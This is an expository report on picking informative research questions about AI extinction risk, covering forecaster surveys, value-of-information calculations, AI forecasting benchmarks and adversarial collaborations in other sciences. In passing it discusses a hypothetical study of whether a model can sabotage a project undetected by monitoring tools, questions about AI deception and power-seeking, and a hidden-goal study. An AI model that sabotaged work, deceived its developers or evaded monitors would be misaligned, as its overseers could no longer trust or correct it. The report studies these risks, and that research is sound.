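The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom had taken part in the 2023 collaboration, spent about a minute judging each question. Five people who knew the concerned experts well ranked the questions as they thought those experts would. The researchers used both sets of judgments to choose questions for a longer survey, in which the superforecasters were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each. Thirteen of the interview questions were included in this survey. Eleven concerned experts also took part but answered only three or six questions each, so no question had more than six expert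 ratings. On average, the superforecasters put U at 0.25% and the experts at 17%.

The table gives the average POM for ten of the questions. All of them came from the interviews except the one about a two-hour exam.

| By | Question | Kind | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Incident | 3.55% | 1.26% |
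| 2030 | Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Economic trend | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| 2030 | Biologists judge that a pathogen able to threaten extinction is feasible and cheap | Expert opinion | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| 2030 | A top company's AI is found to have acted deceptively | Incident or test result | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| 2030 | AI makes large purchases for companies by itself | Capability in use | 0.02% | 0.98% |
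| 2040 | AI beats graduate students in a two-hour exam | Capability test | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| 2050 | AI kills over a million people and the response is weak | Incident and policy | 6.34% | Not asked |
| 2050 | Developers shut down a costly AI because it seeks power | Incident | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| 2070 | AI spending is huge, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | Alignment and policy | 0.54% | 10.19% |
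| 2070 | No aligned AGI exists | Alignment result | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters gave their highest scores mostly to questions about harm that had already happened, while the experts gave theirs mostly to questions about the state of alignment. The 2023 collaboration found a similar split, but this is weak confirmation because the same superforecasters took part in both studies and the experts came from the same pool of candidates. With so few ratings, no difference between any two questions was statistically significant.

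One person could also determine a question's rank. The superforecaster who scored the lockout question at 25% contributed about three of the 3.55 points in its average, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The question about a million deaths also scored high because of one person. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean, arguing that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is a reason to interview more people who think like the outlier, but a funder shouldn't treat 3.55% as the typical skeptic's view.

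The experts' scores averaged 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for later ones, which is discouraging for anyone who wants answers soon. This was one of the few differences in the study that passed a significance test (p = 0.043). The superforecasters rated the nearer and later interview questions about equally, at 1.2% and 1.5%.

The two groups sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same answer. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average have raised their estimates by half, and the superforecasters would have lowered theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI to mean that there was probably no AGI. A question about whether the AGIs that exist are aligned would have distinguished a world without AGI from one with only unaligned AGI.

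Will Aldred, commenting on McCaslin and colleagues' summary of the study, asked why the experts thought a lockout would make extinction more likely, since a warning might also push governments to act. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that few experts had rated the question and that they might not expect society to respond well to that kind of warning. She added that the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration, which included some of these experts, would have become less worried after AI disasters that killed many people. CX's original idea had specified that the response was inadequate, but the question writers dropped that condition, so each forecaster had to guess how the world would react.

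### The comparison with public forecasting platforms

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where members of the public forecast thousands of questions, including hundreds about AI. McCaslin and colleagues chose ten popular ones and asked the superforecasters to rate them in the same way. Nine of the 13 questions from the expert interviews scored higher than all ten of the popular questions.

The lowest scores went to whether a large language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether AI would generate a full-length film from a prompt, both at 0.00%. A question about robots playing soccer scored 0.02%, and one about AI answering questions on a novel scored 0.05%. The highest scores were 0.28%, for whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, and 0.27%, for whether an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test. The superforecasters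 gave the Turing test a 43% chance of being passed by 2030, but a pass would have raised their estimates of extinction by only about a tenth. People often forecast questions because they find them interesting, so it isn't surprising that popular questions provide little information about extinction.

| Average POM | Interview questions | Platform questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving by 2030 | 1.22% | 0.12% | 0.025 |
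| Resolving later | 1.56% | 0.13% | 0.10 |

McCaslin and colleagues describe the interview questions as "nine times more informative" for 2030 and eleven times for later years, or ratios of about ten and twelve. A p-value of 0.025 means a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 40 if the two kinds of question were equally informative. The later gap is less certain. The ratios also depend on the two extreme raters. Replacing the outlier's answer on the lockout question with the average of the other seven lowers the first ratio from ten to between six and seven. Removing the question about a million deaths lowers the second from twelve to below five.

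The researchers also chose the questions in a way that favored the interviews. They filtered the interview questions for high scores, partly using quick ratings from the same superforecasters, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. As a check, they included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the filter rankings. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the platform questions. The advantage may therefore come as much from filtering 75 questions as from interviewing experts. A fairer test would apply the same filter to the 265 AI questions that McCaslin and colleagues collected from the platforms.

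The comparison also uses only skeptics' ratings. The experts rated just two of the platform questions. Of the 13 questions they saw, they ranked the Turing test last but the two-hour exam third, ahead of nine of the 11 interview questions. The study is good evidence that skeptics learn little from popular questions, but it doesn't show that the same is true of experts.

### What a tree adds to a list

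In a tree, the value of a second answer depends on the first, whereas a ranked list values each question as if no other would be answered. Suppose Ana, who puts U at 10%, is considering two studies. The first tests whether a leading AI model can sabotage a project without leaving obvious signs. The second tests whether monitoring tools catch a model that tries. Researchers could run the second study without waiting for the first, by training a model to attempt sabotage.

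Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that the model can do it. Whatever the first study finds, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the tools would miss it. If the model can't do it, she doesn't care how good the tools are.

| First study | Second study | Chance | Ana's probability of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can't sabotage | Either result | 60% | 4% |
| Model can sabotage | Tools catch it | 20% | 8% |
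| Model can sabotage | Tools miss it | 20% | 30% |

The weighted average is 10%, as it must be. The first study would move her to 4% or 19%, which is worth 9.2% of her maximum. The second study alone would move her to 14.4% or 5.6%, which is worth 3.4%, so it would rank far below the first. However, the second study's value depends on the first study's result. It is worth nothing if the first study shows that the model can't sabotage, and 12.7% of her original maximum, nearly four times its value alone, if the first study shows that the model can.

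The order of the studies affects the cost. If each costs $1m, running both at once costs $2m. Running the second only if the first is positive costs $1.4m on average and gives Ana the same forecast. Reversing the order saves nothing, because she would still learn something from the sabotage test however well the tools had performed. Running the studies in sequence takes longer, though, so a funder may prefer to pay for both at once if models change a lot during the first study.

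Some answers overlap, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. McCaslin and colleagues tested this by asking seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions: the lockout, the pathogen, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. In a simpler tree with only the pathogen and the deaths, the chance that both happen is 2.82%, and the probability of extinction if they do is 6.21%. That branch accounts for nearly a fifth of the 0.94%.

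In the earlier survey, the four events, each considered on its own, multiplied the superforecasters' estimates by averages of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. If those effects compounded, all four events together would multiply an estimate by about 1,400, which would take an estimate of 0.94% far past 100%. The actual figure was 10.7. Part of the difference comes from extreme individual answers in the single-event averages, but a funder who added up the scores on a list would still expect far too much from a program of several studies.

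The average of 0.94% was much higher than the 0.25% recorded in 2023. Two superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 1% to 4.2%. News in the intervening months may have caused the increase, or the exercise of thinking through 16 scenarios may have. If it was the exercise, building the tree changed the beliefs it was supposed to measure.

A tree can also help people compare the reasoning behind their forecasts. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests filling in the structure of another person's forecast with one's own probabilities. If Ben did this with Ana's tree, the two could see whether they disagreed about the sabotage, the tools or the meaning of the results.

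### Expert time and the choice of experts

The method takes a lot of work. Besides 24 hours of interviews and the time spent writing 75 questions, the longer ratings would have taken the superforecasters about 58 hours at the suggested pace. Experts were happy to be interviewed but less willing to rate questions afterward. The number of combinations also doubles with each question added to a tree, so ten questions would require forecasts for 1,024 scenarios. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that yield only one or two finished questions each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, gives the scarcity of experts and the cost of consulting them as reasons to test AI models as substitutes. So far, *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) has found that even the best models tested propose questions only slightly more informative than a baseline with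 random timing.

Many forecasters at first gave conditional forecasts that broke the averaging rule. The survey software flagged impossible answers and asked for new ones, and staff followed up on any that remained. These corrections make the final numbers consistent but not necessarily right. A forecaster can resolve a conflict by lowering the chance of the event, lowering the forecast after a yes, or raising the starting estimate, and each change gives the question a different VOI.

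The results also depend heavily on which experts were interviewed. The researchers found them through their funder and their own contacts. They wanted a mix of views, but 13 of the 21 experts put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%. CX alone supplied the top 2030 question for both the superforecasters and the experts, as well as each group's top later question, so every list would have had a different top question without that interview.

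The filter may have removed other good questions. For 2030, the rankings by people who knew the experts were negatively correlated with the experts' own ratings. The question about AI making purchases, which the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. Some of the 62 interview questions that never reached the longer survey might have done equally well.

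### Informative questions that no experiment can answer

Grant-funded research could answer few of the high-scoring questions. A study cannot establish whether AI will kill a million people, and deep-learning revenue depends on customers. A laboratory test could show that a model seeks power, but that question resolves yes only if the model's developers also try to disable or destroy it. The question about deception comes closest to being testable, because it can resolve yes if a top AI company reports that one of its leading models behaved deceptively. Researchers could deliberately look for such behavior.

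For the other questions, a funder could treat the crux as a new ultimate question and ask which experiments would change people's forecasts of it. For example, a study of how AI systems behave when connected to simulated weapons might change the forecast of a million deaths. But if a study bears on extinction only through the crux, its belief VOI can't be higher than the crux's own, and will usually be much lower. For the average superforecaster, a study that bears on extinction only through the power-seeking question could therefore have at most 1.59% of the maximum belief VOI.

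Some of the rejected questions were closer to experiments a laboratory could run. One interviewee wanted to know whether models become less aligned as they grow, and the question writers turned this into a comparison of the largest public model with a similar one a tenth of its size on a standard alignment test. Another asked whether, by 2027, researchers would have tools to meaningfully interpret the inner workings of the largest language models. Neither question got past the one-minute round, so a funder looking for experiments should search the rejected questions as well as the winners.

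## Language models as sources of cruxes and conditional forecasts

Finding cruxes by debate or interview takes people weeks, and McCaslin and colleagues had trouble getting experts to rate the resulting cruxes. A language model can propose cruxes within minutes and answer any number of conditional questions. Its answers are useful to a funder only if it can identify questions that matter and correctly estimate what each result would imply.

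### How well AI systems forecast

An AI forecaster is usually a leading language model inside a scaffold, a program that takes it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The latest gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), although professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete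 with the best human forecasters, but he now considers them close (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. The article argues that the test includes questions such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which are unlike the problems with little data that the company's clients bring. It adds that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices. Both objections are relevant to existential risk, for which there is little data and no reliable market price to copy.

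AI progress is also unusually hard for both kinds of forecasters to predict. In early summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists this among their failures.

### Asking a model for its cruxes

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict which questions its own forecasts will depend on. The researchers had a model forecast the same event many times. They define a crux as a factual question on which those forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

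Their main test used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament. A model wrote three scouting reports on each team, and then forecast each game nine times, each time reading a different pair of reports. The researchers compared three ways of finding the cruxes:

1. **In advance.** The model read all six reports and answered five differently worded prompts. These asked for uncertain facts on which reasonable analysts would disagree and which would change the predicted winner.
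2. **From one forecast.** The model extracted the cruxes from the reasoning in a single forecast.
3. **From many forecasts.** The model read the nine forecasts two at a time and named the factual premises on which each pair differed.

The third list served as the standard for the other two. Two cruxes matched if answering one would necessarily answer the other. A small scoring model compared the cruxes, and software grouped the matching ones into clusters. The overlap between two lists is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both. Many clusters hold a single crux and so can't count as overlap, so the researchers also shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and measured the overlap again. They repeated the exercise with 15 events from Metaculus.

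| Cruxes compared with the list from many forecasts | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes named in advance scored below the shuffled figure in 55 of the 59 games. They also scored below it on average under stricter and looser definitions of a match, and with three other families of models. This result is less damning than it sounds when Reber and colleagues describe it as worse than a random shuffle, because shuffling gives the overlap to expect if both lists came from the same pool of questions. A model that named irrelevant questions would score close to zero, so 13.4% means that the tested model anticipated some of its cruxes and missed most.

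The mismatch is partly due to vague cruxes. Before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux from the model was whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. When the researchers asked for cruxes that specific, the gap between the real and shuffled overlap fell from about 25 points to 16. It narrowed only because the shuffled overlap fell, while the real overlap stayed at about 17%.

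The turnover example also shows a weakness in the standard. Anyone could look up how many turnovers Iowa State had forced, and two forecasts might have differed only because one drew on a report that mentioned the number. Some of these "cruxes" therefore reflect what the model had read, and settling them would require no new research. The Metaculus comparison has a different flaw, because the model that named cruxes in advance saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches.

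The matching is also uncertain. The researchers chose their matching instructions by comparing the results with another language model's judgments on 2,000 pairs of cruxes. That model labeled only 34 pairs as matches, and just three of those joined a crux named in advance to one found afterward. The study also weighted every crux equally, so missing a trivial question counted as much as missing a decisive one.

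Despite these problems, the study is a good reason not to choose research questions by asking a model for a list. A funder could instead generate many separate forecasts of U, have a model compare them in pairs, and ask people to estimate the belief VOI of the differences. This would show why one model's forecasts differ, which may not be why Ana and Ben disagree.

CruxBench, the test by Dai and colleagues, measures how much the answer to each crux matters. They gave eight models news articles about 293 questions on Polymarket, a betting site, and asked for one crux per question that would be settled within a given 30-day window. They then measured how far the market price moved between the day before the crux was answered and the day after, using the divergence in the VOI formula with base-2 logarithms. The best model's cruxes scored 0.016 bits on average. A random moment in the same window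 scored 0.007 bits, and the moment of the largest price move, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.129 bits.

Small differences in wording had large effects. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, one model asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted to the arrests, and moved it by 0.002 bits.

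CruxBench can rank models, but funders need a ranking of individual cruxes, which it can't provide. A crux's value of information (VOI) is an average over both possible answers, but only one answer occurs, so nobody observes what the price would have been after the other.

### Mapping a debate from recordings

Researchers can also use language models to analyze existing public statements and identify why people disagree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did this in *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast. Two language models performed each task separately, and a third combined their answers.

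1. Collect what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. Break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, adding any premise the speaker took for granted. Label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.
3. Pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, and keep the pairs that no one person could consistently believe.
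4. Find the premises that contradict each other, and separate the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled.

This left 7,526 contradictory pairs of conclusions about existential risk. The table compares what the two sides disagreed about with what they talked about.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
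| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgments | 11.1% | 16.6% |

One pair was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates are at opposite ends of the range. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AIs could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies when there may be no second chance.

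Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This is good evidence that the second step worked, but the percentages in the table also depend on how the models sorted the contradictions in the fourth step.

Koçak and colleagues say that their method gives an onlooker "much of the same map" as the 2023 collaboration, which needed months of work from the disputants. Both studies found that the dispute is mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. This agreement is limited evidence for the method, because a person's values have little bearing on how likely extinction is. The method can find moral disagreement on other subjects, however. In arguments about AI companions, value judgments made up a third of the disagreements.

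The podcast map contains no probabilities, so it can't show which disagreements matter most. LeCun reached his conclusion by three parallel arguments, and disproving one might barely change his estimate. Yampolskiy's conclusion rested on a single chain of claims, but the map doesn't show how confident he was in each link. Counting the speakers who use an argument doesn't solve this problem, because a popular argument can still yield a question with no belief VOI, as instrumental convergence did in the 2023 collaboration. A funder could use the map as a cheap source of candidate questions, but would still have to ask the people who disagree for their forecasts.

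### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which runs every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, with at most one model from each family. It publishes the median of their four forecasts.

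The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population.

| AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models came from only two companies, OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5), and both companies build the technology in question. Models trained on much of the same text may also share mistakes that taking a median won't remove.

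AIRO also collects conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks if progress is faster or slower than predicted. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble. That factor would raise the median forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

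These figures allow a rough estimate of belief VOI. If faster and slower progress are equally likely and the forecast given faster progress is 0.67%, the averaging rule gives a forecast of 0.27% given slower progress. The question is then worth about 1.4% of the maximum, close to the scores of the leading questions in the 2023 collaboration, though those had a different ultimate question. A funder can't buy the answer to a question about the pace of progress, but could ask the same models about the possible results of a proposed experiment.

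The institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to human judgment and calls its forecasts for policy scenarios preliminary. It also warns that AIRO's figures for smaller incidents include those that qualify through illness or economic damage instead of deaths. It trusts the models mainly because of their accuracy on ForecastBench, which it says gives "some basis" for confidence. ForecastBench can score only questions that have already been settled, and most of the risk AIRO estimates concerns questions that will not be settled for decades.

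### Whether the conditional forecasts are any good

A system can be excellent at predicting whether B will happen but poor at predicting whether B will happen if A does. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in late 2025, AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional was. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AIs were still worse at this than top superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

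Buyers will rarely find out whether these forecasts were right, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. For example, the superforecaster whose forecast would have moved to 10% after an AI lockout gave the lockout only a one-in-200 chance.

An accurate conditional forecast may reflect what an event signals rather than what it causes. Alexander passes on a suggestion for separating the two by having an AI forecast the outcome under every combination of the relevant background conditions, then comparing cases that differ only in whether the event happens. A human panel couldn't forecast that many combinations, but a model could do so with little effort. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

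Researchers can get around the scoring problem in a simulated world, because they can run it many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete, at turn 60 and played each one onward 1,000 times with different random events. If a civilization built a certain wonder in 300 of a game's continuations, the true probability was 30%. For the conditional questions, they told a model one fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked it to revise an earlier forecast. The correct answer was the event's frequency among the continuations in which that fact held.

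Twenty-four models answered 400 of these questions. Where the fact made a substantial difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the forecasts were no more accurate after the models learned the fact. The average squared error was 0.119, equivalent to a typical miss of about 34 percentage points. Ignoring the fact and using the event's frequency in other games would have given a lower error of 0.064.

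Much of the error came from poor starting forecasts. A forecaster who knew the true probability of the event and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. Still, the wrong-sized updates are a serious problem for ranking cruxes because VOI is very sensitive to the conditional forecasts.

The models did better with a simulated epidemic, in which Lee and colleagues intervened directly by vaccinating 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This task may have been easier because the effects of vaccines are well documented, unlike those of most AI safety measures.

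A third simulation, of a city, tested forecasts of rare events. For events with an average probability of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The same overestimation could inflate AIRO's estimates, but it comes partly from how the researchers selected the questions. If they pick events they already know are rare, the forecasts of anyone who is unsure of the true odds will look too high.

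These results probably understate what the best systems can do. Lee and colleagues ran the models on their lowest reasoning settings where they could, while commercial forecasters do extensive research before answering. Freeciv's computer-controlled players are also much simpler than governments or companies.

CruxBench provides some real-world evidence that is more encouraging. Dai and colleagues had three smaller models forecast each market question with and without being told how one crux had turned out. With the best model's cruxes, knowing the answer improved the average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. This tests conditional forecasts only for the answers that occurred, and those answers arrived at most a few months before the final outcome.

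### What a fair test would need

A fair test for funders would use several hundred studies or events due within a year, each paired with a later outcome that will also be known soon. Before any results arrived, AI systems and superforecasters would each estimate the chance of each result, the chance of the later outcome, and the chance of that outcome given each result. The organizers would score the conditional forecasts whose conditions were met and compare each with the same forecaster's unconditional forecast of the outcome. A system would get credit only for how much the result improved its forecast, not for general knowledge of the subject. The conditions should have close to even odds, because forecasts that assume a condition with a 5% chance will go unscored 95% of the time.

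The test should also avoid questions with a market price to copy, and it should include placebos, which are conditions that contain no real information. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) added such conditions in an earlier paper, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*. One model's error barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165, as it should if the model responds to the content of a condition rather than the word "if". The organizers could also use the scenarios from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast catastrophes under different assumptions about AI progress. AIs and people might update in similar ways, though that wouldn't prove either right.

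None of this would test a conditional forecast about 2100. But belief VOI measures how far a result would move particular people, and researchers can check that as soon as the result is known. They could ask an AI, Ana and Ben to predict what Ana and Ben will say after the hidden-goal study, then run the study and see whose predictions were closer. Kahneman's experience and the 2023 collaboration both suggest that people are poor at predicting their own changes of mind. An AI that predicted those changes better could help a funder choose between studies even if its own forecasts of extinction were useless.

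## Adversarial collaborations that ran the agreed experiment

None of the AI risk exercises ran an experiment on the cruxes it found. In neuroscience and psychology, some researchers with opposing views have agreed on a test, run it and published the result together. Their experience shows how people respond to the results of a test they agreed on.

### Two theories of consciousness

The largest of these collaborations compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to that network. Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence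 itself. Its supporters expect to find that network mainly at the back of the brain.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the Cogitate Consortium, which brought together both camps and researchers who favored neither. The theorists helped write the predictions, the pass and fail criteria and the interpretation of each outcome, but took no part in data collection or analysis. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* before the consortium presented its results publicly. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

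The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few targets. The neutral teams scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which gives precise timing. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. For the two kinds of scan, the teams used a third of the data to settle their methods, then ran the fixed analysis on the rest.

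| Question | Workspace theory | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Predicted the prefrontal cortex. It held the category (face or object) but little or nothing about which way a face was turned. | Predicted the back of the brain, with the front adding nothing. Confirmed, but agreed beforehand not to be critical. |
| What happens while an image stays visible? | Predicted a prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it goes. The second burst was missing. | Predicted activity at the back lasting as long as the image. Passed. |
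| Which areas synchronize? | Predicted a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and areas specialized for faces or objects. Absent on the agreed measure, present on an exploratory one. | Predicted a sustained link within the back of the brain. Absent on both measures. |

The absence of the predicted burst is strong evidence against workspace theory's account, because none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although the same analysis found it in ten electrodes elsewhere. The absence of the predicted link is weaker evidence against IIT, because the patients had only 12 electrodes in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

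The criteria for passing were also lenient, since a theory could pass the test on duration if its prediction held for any one feature of the image. IIT passed even though only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces kept responding for as long as the image lasted. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, while people could still see the face. Under a stricter criterion, IIT would have failed on the same data.

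### The theorists' response and the public quarrel

Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Each camp wrote its own interpretation, and workspace theorists have since published another, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Neither camp gave up its theory. The experiment tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs, and Ferrante and colleagues had pointed out that theorists could revise those claims while keeping the mathematical or computational core of their theories. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

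In 1998 Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that neuroscientists would find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts how Koch conceded in 2023. But the bet was about how fast the field would progress, so he could lose it without giving up IIT.

The consortium presented its first results in 2023, after what Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes as a five-year collaboration. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau posted the review online and then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticized the experiment and called IIT pseudoscience,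 according to The New York Times (2025).

The two camps agreed that the test was fair, but others in the field were still free to dispute it. A funder planning such a project on AI risk should show the predictions to likely critics outside both camps before anyone collects data.

### Political ideology and rigid beliefs

Philip Tetlock, who helped plan the 2022 tournament, and his University of Pennsylvania colleague Cory Clark promote adversarial collaboration. One of their projects, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), examined whose political beliefs respond least to evidence. The team included people who had published in support of each of three answers: conservatives, people at both extremes, and neither side more than the other.

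They began with 44 measures of rigidity from the literature and dropped any that even one adversary thought flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. Participants rated the accuracy of a political statement from 0 to 100, read evidence for it and rated it again. Each statement favoring the left had a counterpart favoring the right. The team chose the statements and sources after a pretest on 2,012 people. A moderator who had not helped design the study ran the analysis.

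The two main studies had 6,181 participants in total. Conservatives raised their ratings by an average of 17.7 points in one study and 12.8 in the other, while liberals raised theirs by 20.4 and 14.7. In the combined data, people one standard deviation more conservative than average changed their ratings by about one point less, and people one standard deviation more extreme changed theirs by 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

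The adversaries agree on these numbers but interpret them differently. They had chosen not to set the smallest effect that would count, and they expect some scholars to see reasonably strong support for the view that conservatives are more rigid, and others to see the same for symmetry. In another collaboration, *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, one side preregistered 20% as a problematic level of support for restrictions, though it admitted the figure was somewhat arbitrary. Even an arbitrary threshold is useful to a funder, because nobody can change it after seeing the data.

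Bowes and colleagues write that researchers, including themselves, may need to update their beliefs, but they don't report what each adversary believed before and after the experiment. A short report of evidence changed participants' views by 13 to 20 points on average, whereas Field's essays on AI risk barely changed anyone's. This is mildly encouraging for the funding proposal, though some of the change may be politeness, since participants could guess what the researchers hoped to see.

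### A dispute that AI helped to organize

Another Pennsylvania project does report that its adversaries shifted their views. When people see a crowd of faces, they tend to overestimate the share that belongs to a minority. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the minority in the crowd is also a minority where they live. In Mellers, Yuan and colleagues' *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, the two groups agreed on a test with help from language models.

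The models extracted and organized each side's claims so that the team could identify the central disagreements, and generated initial experimental designs. The human collaborators refined these designs into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. This separates an effect of the faces from an effect of where people live. Participants overestimated the minority's share, and did so more when it was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together.

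Mellers and colleagues present their study as an illustration and did not compare their procedure with a collaboration that used no AI. The study therefore can't show whether the models improved the design or whether the camps would have converged anyway. The question was also narrow, and it is much easier for a psychologist to accept that neighborhoods affect how people judge a crowd than to give up a theory of consciousness.

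For AI risk, the same procedure could turn Koçak and colleagues' podcast map into draft experiments. Skeptics might reasonably object to using a language model as the impartial organizer of a dispute about language models. To address this, two models from different companies could do the work, and either side could reject a summary of its own position.

### The Bayesian version

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, argue that too much concern with falsifying theories has held the method back. They would treat a collaboration as a series of Bayesian updates, so that a study can count without being decisive. A simple version has three steps:

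1. For every candidate experiment, each side states the probability of each result if its theory is right. These probabilities are called likelihoods.
2. The sides run the experiment that they expect to reveal most about which theory is right.
3. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, using the likelihoods on record.

The usual criterion for step 2 is expected information gain, which is belief VOI with "this theory is right" in place of U. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment can provide at most one bit of information about which is right.

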